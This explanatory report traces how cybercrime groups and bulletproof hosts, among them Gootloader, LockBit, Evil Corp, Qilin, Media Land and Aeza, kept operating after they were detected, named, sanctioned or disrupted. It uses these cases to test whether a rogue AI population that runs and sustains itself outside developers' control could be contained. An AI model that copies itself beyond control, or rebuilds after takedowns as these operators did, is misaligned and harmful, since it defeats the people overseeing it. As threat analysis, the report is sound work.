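# Cybercrime operations that were identified but not stopped, and what they suggest about containing rogue AI

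## What is the difference between detecting, attributing and disrupting a criminal operation?

Cybercrime operations often run for years after investigators have found and named them, and some continue after prosecutors have charged the suspected leaders. Noticing an attack, working out who is behind it and stopping them are separate jobs. Different organisations do them, with different evidence and legal powers, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

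In a recent example, US officials announced on 12 November 2026 that they had disrupted Gootloader, malicious software that criminals used to get into company networks. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers worldwide since 2018. Ransomware attacks involving Gootloader had at least 44 US victims, with losses of about $28.8 million, according to the same release.

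Researchers had known about the operation for most of that time. The British security company Sophos announced the name Gootloader to the press on 1 March 2021, in *Gootloader Delivers A Range of Malware Including Ransomware* (2021), more than five and a half years before the disruption. Researchers knew about parts of the operation even earlier. Sophos' *“Gootloader” expands its payload delivery options* explains that the company and other experts had previously discussed the delivery method together with Gootkit, a program for stealing bank logins that it delivered. Sophos gave the method its own name once criminals were using it to deliver a wider range of programs.

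That shared history may be why accounts of Gootloader's age differ. The Justice Department dates it to 2018, while *Gootloader Returns*, by the security company Huntress, says it has been active since 2020. Szappanos's *Gootloader inside out*, a Sophos analysis from January 2025, found that Gootloader's search-engine trick had hardly changed in nearly eight years, which would date it to 2017.

The operators broke into legitimate websites built with WordPress, a common publishing program, and planted material that search engines ranked highly for very narrow queries. In one case, the website of a Canadian medical practice that delivers babies was Google's top result for a particular kind of real estate agreement. Visitors who clicked the result saw a fake message board, where someone appeared to have asked the same question in the same words and an administrator had replied with a download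 link. The download contained a small script, and opening it started a series of steps that installed more malware.

The chain often ended in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Many ransomware groups also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

Gootloader's operators left that last stage to others. According to warrants that the Justice Department cites, they added infected computers to a botnet, a network of infected devices controlled remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. They used it to infect more computers, then sold ransomware groups access to those computers.

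### Detection and identification

Detection means noticing malicious activity. The evidence is technical, such as an unfamiliar program running on a computer or traffic to an unrecognised server. The computer's owner has some of this evidence, and the company that supplies the owner's security software often has more.

Gootloader's operators worked to hide this evidence. Their code showed the fake message board only to visitors who came from a search engine and were in targeted countries. After one visit, it blocked the visitor's internet address and the range of neighbouring addresses for 24 hours. Szappanos found that owners of hacked sites often could not trigger the malicious page on their own sites or find the changes in their files.

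An owner who detects an infection can clean the machine, but outsiders can mostly only send warnings. The security news site CyberScoop reported that the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that collects data on infections worldwide, had sent alerts about Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program, to response teams in 175 countries and to more than 10,000 network owners. It was up to the recipients whether the infected computers were then cleaned.

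Identification means linking separate incidents to one operation by their similarities and naming that operation, without knowing who runs it. Sophos noticed that the fake message boards looked the same in every language, with the same five-petal flower icon for the questioner and hourglass for the "Admin". Security companies do most of the naming because they have many customers and can see similarities that a single victim could not.

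They can also publish what they know and update their products to block the malware, but the operators can respond. Szappanos describes a search rule that caught thousands of Gootloader's first-stage scripts with no false alarms. The operators later rewrote the script, and the rule stopped working.

### Attribution

Attribution means establishing which people, organisation, state or AI system is responsible. Similarities in code are rarely enough, so investigators need evidence that leads to a person, such as payment records, server rental details, private messages or a seized laptop. Hosting companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and telephone companies hold much of this material, and police usually need a legal order to get it. If the company is abroad, they also need another government's help. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they are often unwilling to reveal how they know it.

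The public version of an attribution may not name anyone. Microsoft's threat intelligence team uses the label Storm-0494 for the actor behind Gootloader infections, and Huntress describes how that actor passes access to a group labelled Vanilla Tempest, which deploys Rhysida and other ransomware. Companies can use these labels to compare findings, group related intrusions and describe how two groups divide the work, but the labels don't identify anyone a prosecutor could charge.

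Police may have got further than the labels suggest. The Dutch national police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports investigative actions aimed at the unnamed main suspect in the Gootloader case. So somebody has probably attributed the operation to at least one person, though outsiders cannot judge how confidently.

Governments hold almost all the power to act on an attribution. Prosecutors can bring charges and ask a court to confiscate money, and ministries can impose sanctions. A security company that works out who an attacker is can do little more than publish the name or give it to the police.

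### Disruption and suppression

Disrupting an operation means interrupting it, for example by seizing servers, arresting people, freezing money or cutting network access. A takedown is a coordinated disruption of an operation's infrastructure, usually by police working with private partners.

The most useful evidence for a takedown is a map of the servers and web addresses that the operation depends on. Private companies often produce this map. When police moved against the password-stealing program StealC in June 2026, the security company ESET supplied technical analysis and tracking of the infrastructure. But the legal power to shut the infrastructure down belongs to courts and police in the countries where the machines are, and to the companies that rent out servers and register web addresses.

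In November 2026, police from nine countries acted against Gootloader, StealC and CastleRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers remotely. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports totals of 235 servers and 257 domains (registered web addresses). Gootloader accounted for 14 of the servers and 218 of the domains, and police also cleaned 681 infected websites. US officials needed a court's permission for their part of the operation because they were removing malware from other people's machines.

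Suppression means ending an operation so that it does not return under the same or another name. It is much harder to show than disruption, because the evidence is that the operation has stayed away, which can only be established by continued monitoring after the takedown. An operation can return even after a long silence. Huntress saw Gootloader resurface briefly in March 2025, go quiet, and come back in October with new ways of disguising its files. In two of the three infections Huntress then observed, the intruders took over the server that controls accounts across the victim's network within 17 hours.

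No single body has the power to suppress an operation. Police can seize the servers, but the operators may still have their code, savings and customers. Suppression usually requires that the operators be jailed, or lose enough of these assets that they can't start again or no longer find it worthwhile.

### How the steps come apart

Real cases can skip some of the five steps, go through them in reverse or get stuck at one.

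For years, Gootloader was a named operation with no publicly known operator. Attribution can also come without effective disruption. LockBit, a ransomware group, kept claiming victims after US prosecutors had named and charged the man they say led it.

Disrupting an operation does not require an arrest or even a suspect. Police can seize a server without knowing who rents it. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that the November 2026 action involved no arrests, criminal charges or cryptocurrency seizures. In March 2026, US authorities disrupted four botnets of devices such as web cameras, Wi-Fi routers and TV boxes. CyberScoop reported that they did not name the people involved or formally announce any arrests.

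Public attribution sometimes comes after disruption. In 2023, the FBI and its partners crippled Qakbot, a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. When the department later announced charges against Gallyamov, the botnet's alleged leader, an FBI official said he had continued supplying malware to ransomware gangs by other methods after the takedown. If that is true, the takedown crippled the botnet but did not end the business behind it.

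StealC shows how quickly a disrupted operation can return. In June 2026, police and Microsoft announced that they had dismantled hundreds of servers and domains linked to StealC and other malware, and investigators restricted access to €41 million in cryptocurrency. By November, the network had been rebuilt and needed to be taken down again.

German investigators traced the new network to Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider that the FBI had seized in October. An ordinary hosting company rents out servers and usually cuts off customers it finds using them for crime. Customers pay a bulletproof host to ignore complaints about them and help them stay online.

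Repeated disruption might still wear down an operation like StealC, even if no single police action ends it. The Dutch police had been watching continuously for new StealC servers since June, and Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, argued that anyone who rebuilds after a police action leaves new leads. But five months is too short to tell, and other malware has come back after a longer wait. DanaBot, which an international operation dismantled in May 2025, was active again about six months later with rebuilt infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). A few quiet weeks after November 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence that Gootloader is finished.

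### Containment

Containment, unlike suppression, means keeping an operation's size and harm below some limit, whether or not anyone ends it. An operation can survive for a decade and stay small, and a defender who cannot end it might reasonably settle for that. Conversely, police could completely suppress one seller of network access, but the total harm might hardly change if the ransomware groups bought their access from somebody else.

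We can't say an operation is contained without saying what the limit is, and it is easy to pick a limit afterward that makes any number look acceptable. Gootloader's reported losses average roughly $3.6 million a year over eight years, which somebody could call contained, but that figure covers only ransomware attacks on US victims that investigators managed to connect to Gootloader.

An operation may stay small because defenders are holding it down, or because its operators are content with a modest income and a low profile. Only the first is containment that defenders can rely on, because operators can change their minds. Two counts give a rough idea of Gootloader's size. In 2021 Sophos estimated that about 400 servers hosting hacked websites were in use at any given time, and in 2026 police cleaned 681 websites. The counts measure different things, so they cannot show that the network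 grew, but they give no sign that five years of publicity had shrunk it.

### The inference to test

People who worry about cybercrime and people who worry about AI sometimes assume that if defenders can detect an operation, they can contain it, taking the steps in between for granted.

The AI version concerns a rogue AI population, meaning copies of AI agents that run and sustain themselves without the permission or control of any developer or operator. Such agents would have to rent computers or break into them. Either would leave traces in bills, payments and network traffic, so somebody would probably notice. This may seem reassuring, because even if nobody could delete every copy, a population that everyone can see might at least stay small.

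There is no long record of rogue AI populations to show whether visibility limits them, but criminal groups have long run software on rented and stolen machines, and rebuilt after losing them, while companies and police watched. The comparison is imperfect, but it can show whether visibility has limited operations with some of the same needs.

Detecting a criminal operation could limit it if detection leads to disruption often enough. Being watched could also hinder the operators even without disruption, because those who must keep rewriting their code and moving their servers have less time and money for attacks.

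## How did named ransomware groups keep working after they were identified?

Many ransomware groups choose a public name, advertise under it and run a website listing the organisations they say they have attacked. LockBit, Evil Corp and Qilin kept extorting money for years after investigators learned of them, although police infiltrated LockBit's servers, governments sanctioned Evil Corp, and Japanese police arrested a man suspected of developing software for Qilin.

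### How ransomware-as-a-service divides the work

Many ransomware groups work a bit like franchises. In this model, called ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies extortion software and a payment site to outside attackers, called affiliates, in return for a share of each ransom.

Affiliates need access to a victim's network before they can attack it. Some break in themselves, while others buy access from a broker, who may sell stolen passwords or control of a computer already infected with malware such as Gootloader. The security company Kaspersky believes that brokers have industrialised this trade, according to Techzine's *On Anti-Ransomware Day, some good news arrives for cyber defenders*.

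Once inside, the affiliate steals files, then uses the core group's software to build a copy of the ransomware for that attack. The ransomware leaves a note with a link to a private chat page, where the affiliate usually negotiates. If the victim refuses to pay, the group can list the victim on a leak site, a website where it publishes stolen data.

The core group writes the software, runs the servers and recruits affiliates. US prosecutors say LockBit's leader typically kept 20% of each ransom and the affiliate kept the rest.

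The core group also has a reputation to protect. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), a quarterly report by an Israeli security company, explains that large groups invest in unlocking tools that work, because victims pay only if they expect to get their files back. Short-lived groups have less reason to do so. One small group, Obscura, used faulty software that made any file over 1 gigabyte unrecoverable, even for victims who paid.

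So a ransomware group has commercial reasons to be recognisable. It usually announces its own name, whereas Sophos had to work out that separate Gootloader incidents were connected. The group has presumably decided that the extra business is worth the attention.

Police who seize the core group's servers can get its leak site, control panel, chat records and the keys that unlock victims' files. This can hurt the group badly, but the developers may have copies of the code elsewhere, and they can rent new servers, often from bulletproof hosts such as Media Land, which LockBit used.

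Sometimes the code has spread beyond the group. *LockBit 5.0*, an analysis by Arete, a company that helps ransomware victims, describes how a disgruntled affiliate leaked the program for building LockBit 3.0. Attackers with no connection to the group have used it since, including after police disrupted LockBit.

Affiliates also keep their skills, tools and access to hacked networks when they change groups. For example, the founder of The Gentlemen, one of the largest groups of 2026, had worked with LockBit and two other groups before joining Qilin. The founder, who uses the name Hastalamuerte, left Qilin after a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission. Check Point Research found that the new group had about 14,700 hacked FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks, and 969 working logins for others. The group listed 38 victims within weeks of starting in September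 2025, which strongly suggests that it already had much of this access.

No police action caused that move, but an affiliate whose group had just lost its servers could do the same. According to Check Point Research, affiliates repeatedly scatter after police disrupt their group, and groups that escaped the disruption take them on and grow. This is displacement, the movement of criminals to another group, service, place or method after a disruption. Because of it, we can't tell from a group's decline alone whether the people who worked for it have stopped.

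### How far to trust the victim counts

Most figures for the size of ransomware groups come from leak sites, so they are the criminals' own claims. Groups have reasons to exaggerate, since a long list of victims may attract affiliates and frighten the next company into paying.

After police took over LockBit's leak site in 2024, the group padded a new site with victims from before the police action and took credit for attacks that used other ransomware, according to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, a statement by the National Crime Agency, the British agency that led the operation. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a group called DeadLock published most of its victims for one quarter of 2026 in a single batch. These were apparently older cases that it had not listed before.

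Leak sites also omit some victims. Groups use them mainly to pressure organisations that haven't paid, so a victim that pays quickly may never be listed.

The companies that track these groups disagree about which one is the most active. For the second quarter of 2026, GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware Cyber Threat Insights Report* (2026) puts Qilin narrowly first, with 13% of victims to The Gentlemen's 12%. But Palmer's *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (2026), published that July, reports that the security company ReliaQuest put The Gentlemen first, with 300 incidents over three months. A one-place difference in the rankings therefore means very little, though large changes that last for several quarters are harder to dismiss.

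### LockBit

LockBit's first known attacks date from September 2019. The names of early victims' locked files ended in ".abcd", and by January 2020 the group was advertising on criminal forums as LockBit. Detecting and identifying the group therefore took a few months at most.

LockBit kept growing for the next four years, even though it was well known in the field. It released a second version of its software in June 2021 and a third in March 2022. Check Point Research estimates that, before police acted against it, LockBit accounted for 20–30% of all victims listed on leak sites.

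Police later obtained LockBit's own records, which are better evidence than its leak site. The National Crime Agency found that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and that at least 2,110 victims entered some kind of negotiation. The targets included more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies. Building an attack means preparing a copy of the ransomware, and affiliates probably didn't use every copy. That may be why The Stack's *LockBit leader revealed* reports just over 2,500 attacks for the same period.

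#### Operation Cronos

In February 2024, police from ten countries took control of LockBit's services in Operation Cronos. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that they took 34 servers offline and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Investigators had also infiltrated the group's network, so they learned far more than they would have by only shutting it down. They got the leak site, the affiliates' records and eventually more than 2,500 keys for unlocking victims' files.

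The records were embarrassing for LockBit. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's administrator apologised and announced that the group had expelled the attacker. But the National Crime Agency found that the affiliate had stayed in the programme until the police action, building 127 attacks and receiving several ransoms. LockBit also did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid, and some of its unlocking tools did not work.

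The agency published a list of affiliates' usernames, along with figures on how they had done. Of 194 affiliates, 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Up to 114 had paid thousands to join but apparently never received a ransom. An affiliate reading this would learn that the police might know who he was, and that he had had a less than even chance of earning anything.

LockBit had a new leak site within days, but the National Crime Agency assessed in May 2024 that the group was running at limited capacity. The agency counted 69 active affiliates since February and found that average monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%.

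The real fall in active affiliates was probably smaller than the drop from 194 to 69, because the first figure covers everyone the agency identified up to February 2024, while the second covers those active over less than three months. The agency was also judging its own operation. But evidence from companies that had no part in Cronos points in the same direction and covers a much longer period.

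#### Naming the leader

On 7 May 2024, the UK, the US and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from the Russian city of Voronezh, as LockBit's leader and imposed sanctions on him. He had been confident enough of his anonymity to offer $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. The US now offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

US prosecutors also published a 26-count indictment accusing Khoroshev of attacking more than 2,000 victims and extorting at least $100 million, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024). The Stack reported that US officials put LockBit's total ransoms above $500 million. The two amounts are consistent if the $100 million is Khoroshev's 20% share.

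Public attribution came about three months after the disruption and more than four years after the group got its name. It didn't lead to a trial, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. The sanctions could still reduce LockBit's income, because US law generally forbids paying a sanctioned person, even when a company is trying to recover its own files. Arete expected this to deter victims from paying as long as the group kept the LockBit name.

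#### The comeback and the second decline

LockBit announced version 4.0 in December 2024 and gave affiliates access to it two months later. Arete saw no incidents involving it in 2025. In May 2025, someone hacked LockBit's systems and leaked data from them, which probably hurt the group.

In September 2025 LockBit launched version 5.0 on RAMP, a criminal forum, and required new affiliates to deposit about $500 in bitcoin. If the National Crime Agency was right that earlier affiliates paid thousands, LockBit had become much cheaper to join, perhaps because it could no longer be choosy about affiliates.

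The relaunch seemed to work at first. Check Point Research counted 79 victims listed by LockBit in the last quarter of 2025 and 163 in the first quarter of 2026, which ranked fourth among all groups but was only about 8% of that quarter's total. LockBit listed 85 of the 163 in January, probably using access its affiliates had saved up before the relaunch, then 33 in February and 45 in March. Check Point's analysts thought this looked like a group rebuilding its base of affiliates, assuming the victims were real.

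US organisations also fell from more than half of LockBit's listed victims to 21% in early 2026, with more victims in countries such as Italy and Brazil. LockBit may have been avoiding the countries that had pursued it, or its new affiliates may have come from elsewhere. Sanctions may also explain the change, since there is less point in attacking companies that can't legally pay.

LockBit listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the top ten between July and September, according to Check Point figures reported in Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026). Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (November 2025) had suggested that LockBit's return might draw affiliates back together under one big brand, but a year later this had not happened. Researchers suspect that affiliates who left for rival groups after Cronos had settled into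 new partnerships and saw no reason to return, according to Pogorelec.

Police did not stop LockBit, but they infiltrated it in Operation Cronos, and that operation and the measures that followed seem to have kept it smaller for more than two years. Publicity alone had not kept it from becoming the largest ransomware group in the world.

### Evil Corp

Evil Corp is older than LockBit, and its members have tried much harder to hide which ransomware is theirs. The Russian group made its money from Dridex, a program that appeared in 2014 and stole bank logins. US and British authorities disrupted the Dridex botnet in October 2015 and announced the arrest of one of its administrators, but Dridex was soon spreading again.

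In December 2019, US prosecutors charged Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of Evil Corp, and another member, Igor Turashev. The US Treasury sanctioned the group the same day, saying it had used the Dridex malware to steal more than $100 million. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture or conviction. The group's name and its alleged leader's name and appearance were now public.

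By then Evil Corp had also moved into ransomware. Because of the sanctions, a US victim that paid the group risked breaking the law, as did any insurer or professional negotiator who helped. Evil Corp responded by making it harder for victims to know whom they were paying. It had been using ransomware called BitPaymer, but in 2020 it released WastedLocker, and later used other names, including Hades, PayloadBIN and Macaw.

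Evil Corp kept changing its name because researchers kept connecting the new names to the old group through similarities in code and methods. Some members then took the simpler option of using somebody else's ransomware. The security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to Evil Corp had switched to LockBit. An affiliate of a large ransomware service like LockBit looks much like any other, and LockBit was not yet under sanctions.

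The records police took in Operation Cronos later helped expose this arrangement. In October 2024, the National Crime Agency named Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, whom it described as Yakubets's right-hand man, as a LockBit affiliate. The UK, the US and Australia sanctioned more people connected to Evil Corp at the same time.

These governments also say that the group had ties to the Russian state. The US Treasury says Yakubets was working for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, by 2017. The National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence services had given Evil Corp tasks before 2019, including cyberattacks and espionage against NATO countries. It also said that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former senior FSB officer, had used his influence to protect the group after the 2019 charges. No court has tested these allegations, and the governments have published only some of the evidence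 for them.

The most recent action linked to Evil Corp hit one of its suppliers, a botnet built with malware called SocGholish. Criminals spread SocGholish through hacked WordPress websites, much as Gootloader's operators did, but these sites showed visitors a false warning that their software was out of date. Installing the "update" added the visitor's computer to the botnet, which delivered other malware and ransomware. *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Evil Corp regularly used the botnet.

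In June 2026, police from the Netherlands, Canada, Germany and the US removed SocGholish from about 15,000 websites and took down 106 servers and domains. They cleaned more than 20 times as many websites as in the Gootloader action that November. A Dutch police official called this the beginning of further action against SocGholish.

Cleaning the websites closed a route that Evil Corp had used to find victims. But SocGholish's operators had got into some of the sites with leaked passwords, and they could do so again wherever the owner did not change the password. Evil Corp could also buy access from another seller. The action did not include arresting Yakubets or taking away anything Evil Corp needs to run ransomware itself, so we can't infer much from it about whether the group is near its end.

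### Qilin

Qilin is the best example of a well-known group that is currently thriving. According to Check Point figures reported by Davison, it listed 366 victims between July and September 2026, more than any other group, followed by The Gentlemen with 339. Qilin has been active since 2022, when it used the name Agenda.

German investigators estimate that Qilin demanded $2.9 billion from victims worldwide over four years and received more than $140 million, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). Victims therefore paid about 5% of what Qilin demanded, but that was still enough to make the business worth running.

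Qilin attracted police attention in 2024, after its attack on Synnovis, a blood-testing company, disrupted hospitals in London and contributed to a patient's death. The group quickly returned to attacking other targets. *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany* (Greig, 2026) lists several, including the Japanese drinks company Asahi, which took weeks to recover. In August 2026, Qilin claimed responsibility for an attack on a US law enforcement agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives.

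German police were investigating the group by then. Qilin had attacked a logistics company in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia in September 2024 and demanded $165,000 in bitcoin. Police secretly got into the group's network and the computer of a 28-year-old Russian, whom German media call Vladimir K. They believe he worked mainly as a developer and received a substantial share of the ransoms. They learned from his computer that he was planning a holiday in Japan and alerted the Japanese authorities.

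Japanese police arrested him at a hotel in Osaka on 26 May 2026. According to The Insider, he was flown to Germany on 2 October, though Greig cites a Japanese report that dates the transfer to June. *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* (Cluley, 2026) describes how British coverage has since linked him to the Synnovis attack.

The case went from an attack on one company to an arrest in about 20 months, even though Germany and Japan have no extradition treaty. But the arrest depended on the suspect leaving Russia. Police have identified three other leading members and believe they are in Russia. Those members will presumably be more careful about travelling abroad.

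The arrest has had little visible effect on Qilin so far. The group listed 338 victims in the first quarter of 2026, before the arrest, and 366 in the third. Its share of all listed victims fell from 16% to 13%, but only because other groups grew faster. Arete's October 2026 review also found no notable effect on Qilin's activity.

Qilin may have kept working after the arrest because a developer matters less once the software works, especially if colleagues can maintain it. The affiliates who carry out the attacks were also still free, and the arrest could hardly have frightened them away in the summer because it became widely known only in October. The information police gathered inside Qilin's network may matter more than the arrest. Similar access made Cronos possible, but it is too early to know whether German police can use theirs in the same way.

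### From naming to disruption

LockBit and Qilin were each named about four years before their first serious disruption. For Qilin, this counts a single arrest as serious, which is debatable because little changed afterwards. Authorities disrupted Evil Corp's main malware within about a year of its appearance, but the group continued for many years. Acting early did not help much when the leaders were still free to rebuild.

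These groups are well known partly because they lasted, so they do not show how long a typical group survives. Many groups disappear quickly. Check Point Research found that 14 groups active at the end of 2025 had disappeared by the end of March 2026, though some of the people behind them may have continued under other names.

In the table, "named" means researchers or the criminals had given the operation or its main malware a name. The rankings rely on the groups' own claims about their victims.

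| Group | First known attacks | Named | Alleged leader or senior member publicly identified | First serious disruption | Years from naming to disruption | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2024 (Operation Cronos) | About 4 | Outside the top ten, third quarter of 2026 |
| Evil Corp | 2014 | 2014 (as Dridex) | 2019 | 2015 (Dridex botnet) | About 1 | Police disrupted its supplier SocGholish in June 2026 |
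| Qilin | 2022 | 2022 (as Agenda) | 2026 (first name and initial only) | 2026 (arrest of alleged developer) | About 4 | First, third quarter of 2026 |

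## How do bulletproof hosting companies stay online when their names are known?

LockBit rented servers from the bulletproof host Media Land, and whoever rebuilt the StealC network in 2026 used another, Virtualine. Media Land's operator sold hosting to criminals for about 15 years before the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned him. Aeza, another Russian host, still had a large network more than a year after the US sanctioned it. Bulletproof hosts can last this long even though they ought to be easier to stop than their customers. Unlike a ransomware group, which can hide its servers, a hosting company needs internet addresses that anyone can look up, and it depends on larger companies to carry its traffic.

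### How a host connects to the internet

A hosting company first needs servers. It can put its own in a data centre, or rent them from other companies and rent them out to its customers.

Every machine also needs an internet address, the number that other computers use to reach it. The registry RIPE NCC allocates blocks of addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Organisations with more addresses than they need can lease some out, often through brokers, so a block may pass through several parties. The security company Recorded Future reported in November 2025 that Aeza and several other suspect hosts were using addresses from a block belonging to an Iranian government research organisation.

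That shared origin is only weak evidence that the hosts work together. The owner of a Belgrade host with addresses from the same Iranian block told reporters that hosts use brokers to find the cheapest addresses, and often get ones previously used for crime, according to Detektor's *Beogradska veza* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, because researchers have linked his company to cyberattacks, but a trade in cheap second-hand addresses would also leave unrelated hosts with addresses from the same block.

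The company also needs a network number, formally an autonomous system number, which it gets through the registry. It uses this number to announce to neighbouring networks that traffic for certain address blocks should be sent to it. The neighbours pass the announcement on until routers around the world have the route.

A small host usually pays a larger carrier, called its upstream provider, to pass on these announcements and carry its traffic. Without an upstream provider, the host may still have addresses registered to it, but hardly anyone can reach them.

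Each of these pieces can belong to a different company. Recorded Future found that Virtualine leased at least 14 address blocks that another company, Railnet, announced under its own network number. Railnet had its registered office in Kentucky and routed about 95% of its blocks through aurologic, a German carrier. Someone complaining about a Virtualine customer could therefore write to at least three companies, and each could refer them to another.

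Bulletproof hosting operators sometimes use a real company's name without its knowledge. In April 2025, somebody registered a network number in the name of metaspinner net, a Hamburg software company. Recorded Future saw the falsified agreement and argues that a quick check against the public company register would have exposed it. By October, the network contained more than 76 servers for controlling malware. The operators then moved all twelve of its address blocks to Railnet's network under the name Lanedo, which also belongs to a real German software firm.

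Media Land's operator also sold a form of protection called fast flux. A domain normally leads to one server or a stable group of servers, but under fast flux it leads to a changing set of rented machines that pass traffic to a hidden server. Shutting down one rented machine therefore achieves little. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that 2,240 customer domains led to 179 internet addresses at 19 hosting companies in April 2026.

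Somebody could cut a host off at any of these points, but the host usually has a way round.

| What the host needs | Who could take it away | How the host can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | The data centre or company that rents them out; police in that country | Rent from many companies in several countries |
| Addresses | The registry, or the organisation leasing out the block | Lease other blocks, or transfer the old ones to a new company |
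| Network number | The registry | Register another through a shell company or under a stolen name |
| Connection to the wider internet | The upstream carrier | Switch carriers |
| Domains | The companies that register them; courts | Register new ones |
| Company and bank account | Governments, company registers and banks | Open a new company, or take cryptocurrency |

Action against one part of a bulletproof hosting company can leave the other parts running. When the FBI seized Virtualine in October 2026, it took virtualine.net, the domain of the company's website, according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). Losing the domain makes the company harder for new customers to find, but does not by itself shut down the servers that existing customers rent.

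### Media Land and Yalishanda

Media Land's operator, who called himself Yalishanda, had enabled online crime for almost a decade before the sanctions of November 2025, according to the British National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*.

He had probably started earlier. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) found an advertisement from 2011 in which he allowed customers to host spyware and Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, but forbade them to send spam from his servers.

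Alexander Volosovik hid his identity badly. In 2010 he registered a domain under a spelling of his real name and sent a scan of his passport to a Russian payment company so that it would process sales of counterfeit watches. A source then gave the company's emails to the journalist Brian Krebs.

Researchers from Cisco and Intel 471 ranked Yalishanda among the world's top bulletproof hosts in a 2017 conference talk. Intel 471 knew his real name by then but chose not to publicize it. Krebs published his name, his passport and his link to Media Land on 16 July 2019, more than six years before the sanctions.

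An anonymous commenter on the article complained that security researchers had kept the name secret so they could track him covertly, and that Krebs had ruined years of work. Publishing the name may have done real harm, but by then the covert tracking had gone on for at least two years without leading to an arrest.

US prosecutors secretly charged Volosovik in 2024. On 19 November 2025 the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned him, Media Land, its sister companies and some of his staff. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* describes one of the staff as the man who allegedly collected customers' payments.

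Media Land's network was still running two months later. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* covers a week in late January 2026, when the network was announcing about 2,048 IP addresses. Its machines were scanning the internet for poorly protected devices and hosting websites whose names imitated those of delivery companies. Team Cymru sells network monitoring, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it measured the traffic directly.

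The most serious interruption came from inside Russia. In late April 2026, a customer complained on the criminal forum Exploit that Yalishanda's fast-flux service had been down for several days, and the forum banned him. Intel 471 then found a record showing that a Moscow court had put Volosovik under house arrest. The case concerned illegal payment instruments and related fraud, so it may not have been about his hosting of foreign ransomware groups.

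Intel 471 found that 1,439 of the 2,240 customer domains were still active by June, and that 1,156 of those still led to machines it had previously linked to Yalishanda. The company reports this as about 80% of active domains, but it is only about 52% of the original list. Criminals also abandon domains all the time, so some of the missing ones would probably have gone anyway.

Somebody else may have been maintaining the machines while Volosovik dealt with his legal problems. Intel 471 also suggests that customers may have kept using services he had already set up. In that case, the network would presumably decay as rental contracts ran out.

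Other sellers soon tried to win his customers. Reming, allegedly one of his resellers, launched a separate fast-flux service after the outage, charging $80 per domain. Another seller, fluxy, had started in late March and used some of the same machines, though it isn't clear whether the two had a business relationship.

The EU sanctioned Volosovik, Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud on 13 July 2026. The next day, US prosecutors unsealed their indictment, alleging that victims lost $62 million, and the State Department offered $10 million for information about him and two colleagues. In August, Intel 471 still considered the disruption only partial.

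### Aeza and Hypercore

Aeza started in St Petersburg in 2021 and ran much of its network through a British company, Aeza International. US officials say its customers included the BianLian ransomware group, the Russian online drug market BlackSprut and sellers of password-stealing programs.

Aeza denied wrongdoing. Its co-founder Arseny Penzev told Czech reporters that BlackSprut had been a reseller's customer and that Aeza ended the contract after too many complaints (Vejnbender, 2025, *From Darknet to Disinfo*).

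As with Volosovik, the Russian authorities made the arrests. In April 2025 they detained Penzev and his co-founder on drug charges connected with BlackSprut, and another part-owner took over running the company.

On 1 July 2025 the US sanctioned Aeza Group, Aeza International, two Russian subsidiaries and four of the group's leaders. Besides the usual ban on dealings with Americans, the sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the US and automatically cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned people or companies, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*.

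Aeza started moving its US IP addresses within 24 hours of being sanctioned. Recorded Future saw it reassign them to Smart Digital Ideas, a Serbian company that had appeared in RIPE NCC's database on the evening of the sanctions. Detektor found that a German citizen had founded the company earlier, in Belgrade in 2022. On 4 July at least one block of addresses moved again, to a British company called Hypercore.

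A front company can escape the 50% rule if its owner on paper is an outsider, at least until somebody proves who really controls it. That may be why the new companies needed their own sanctions. The US and the UK sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November 2025, and that day's measures also covered Smart Digital Ideas, Aeza's new director and an Uzbek company. Governments took 20 weeks to respond to a move that Aeza had made in a few days.

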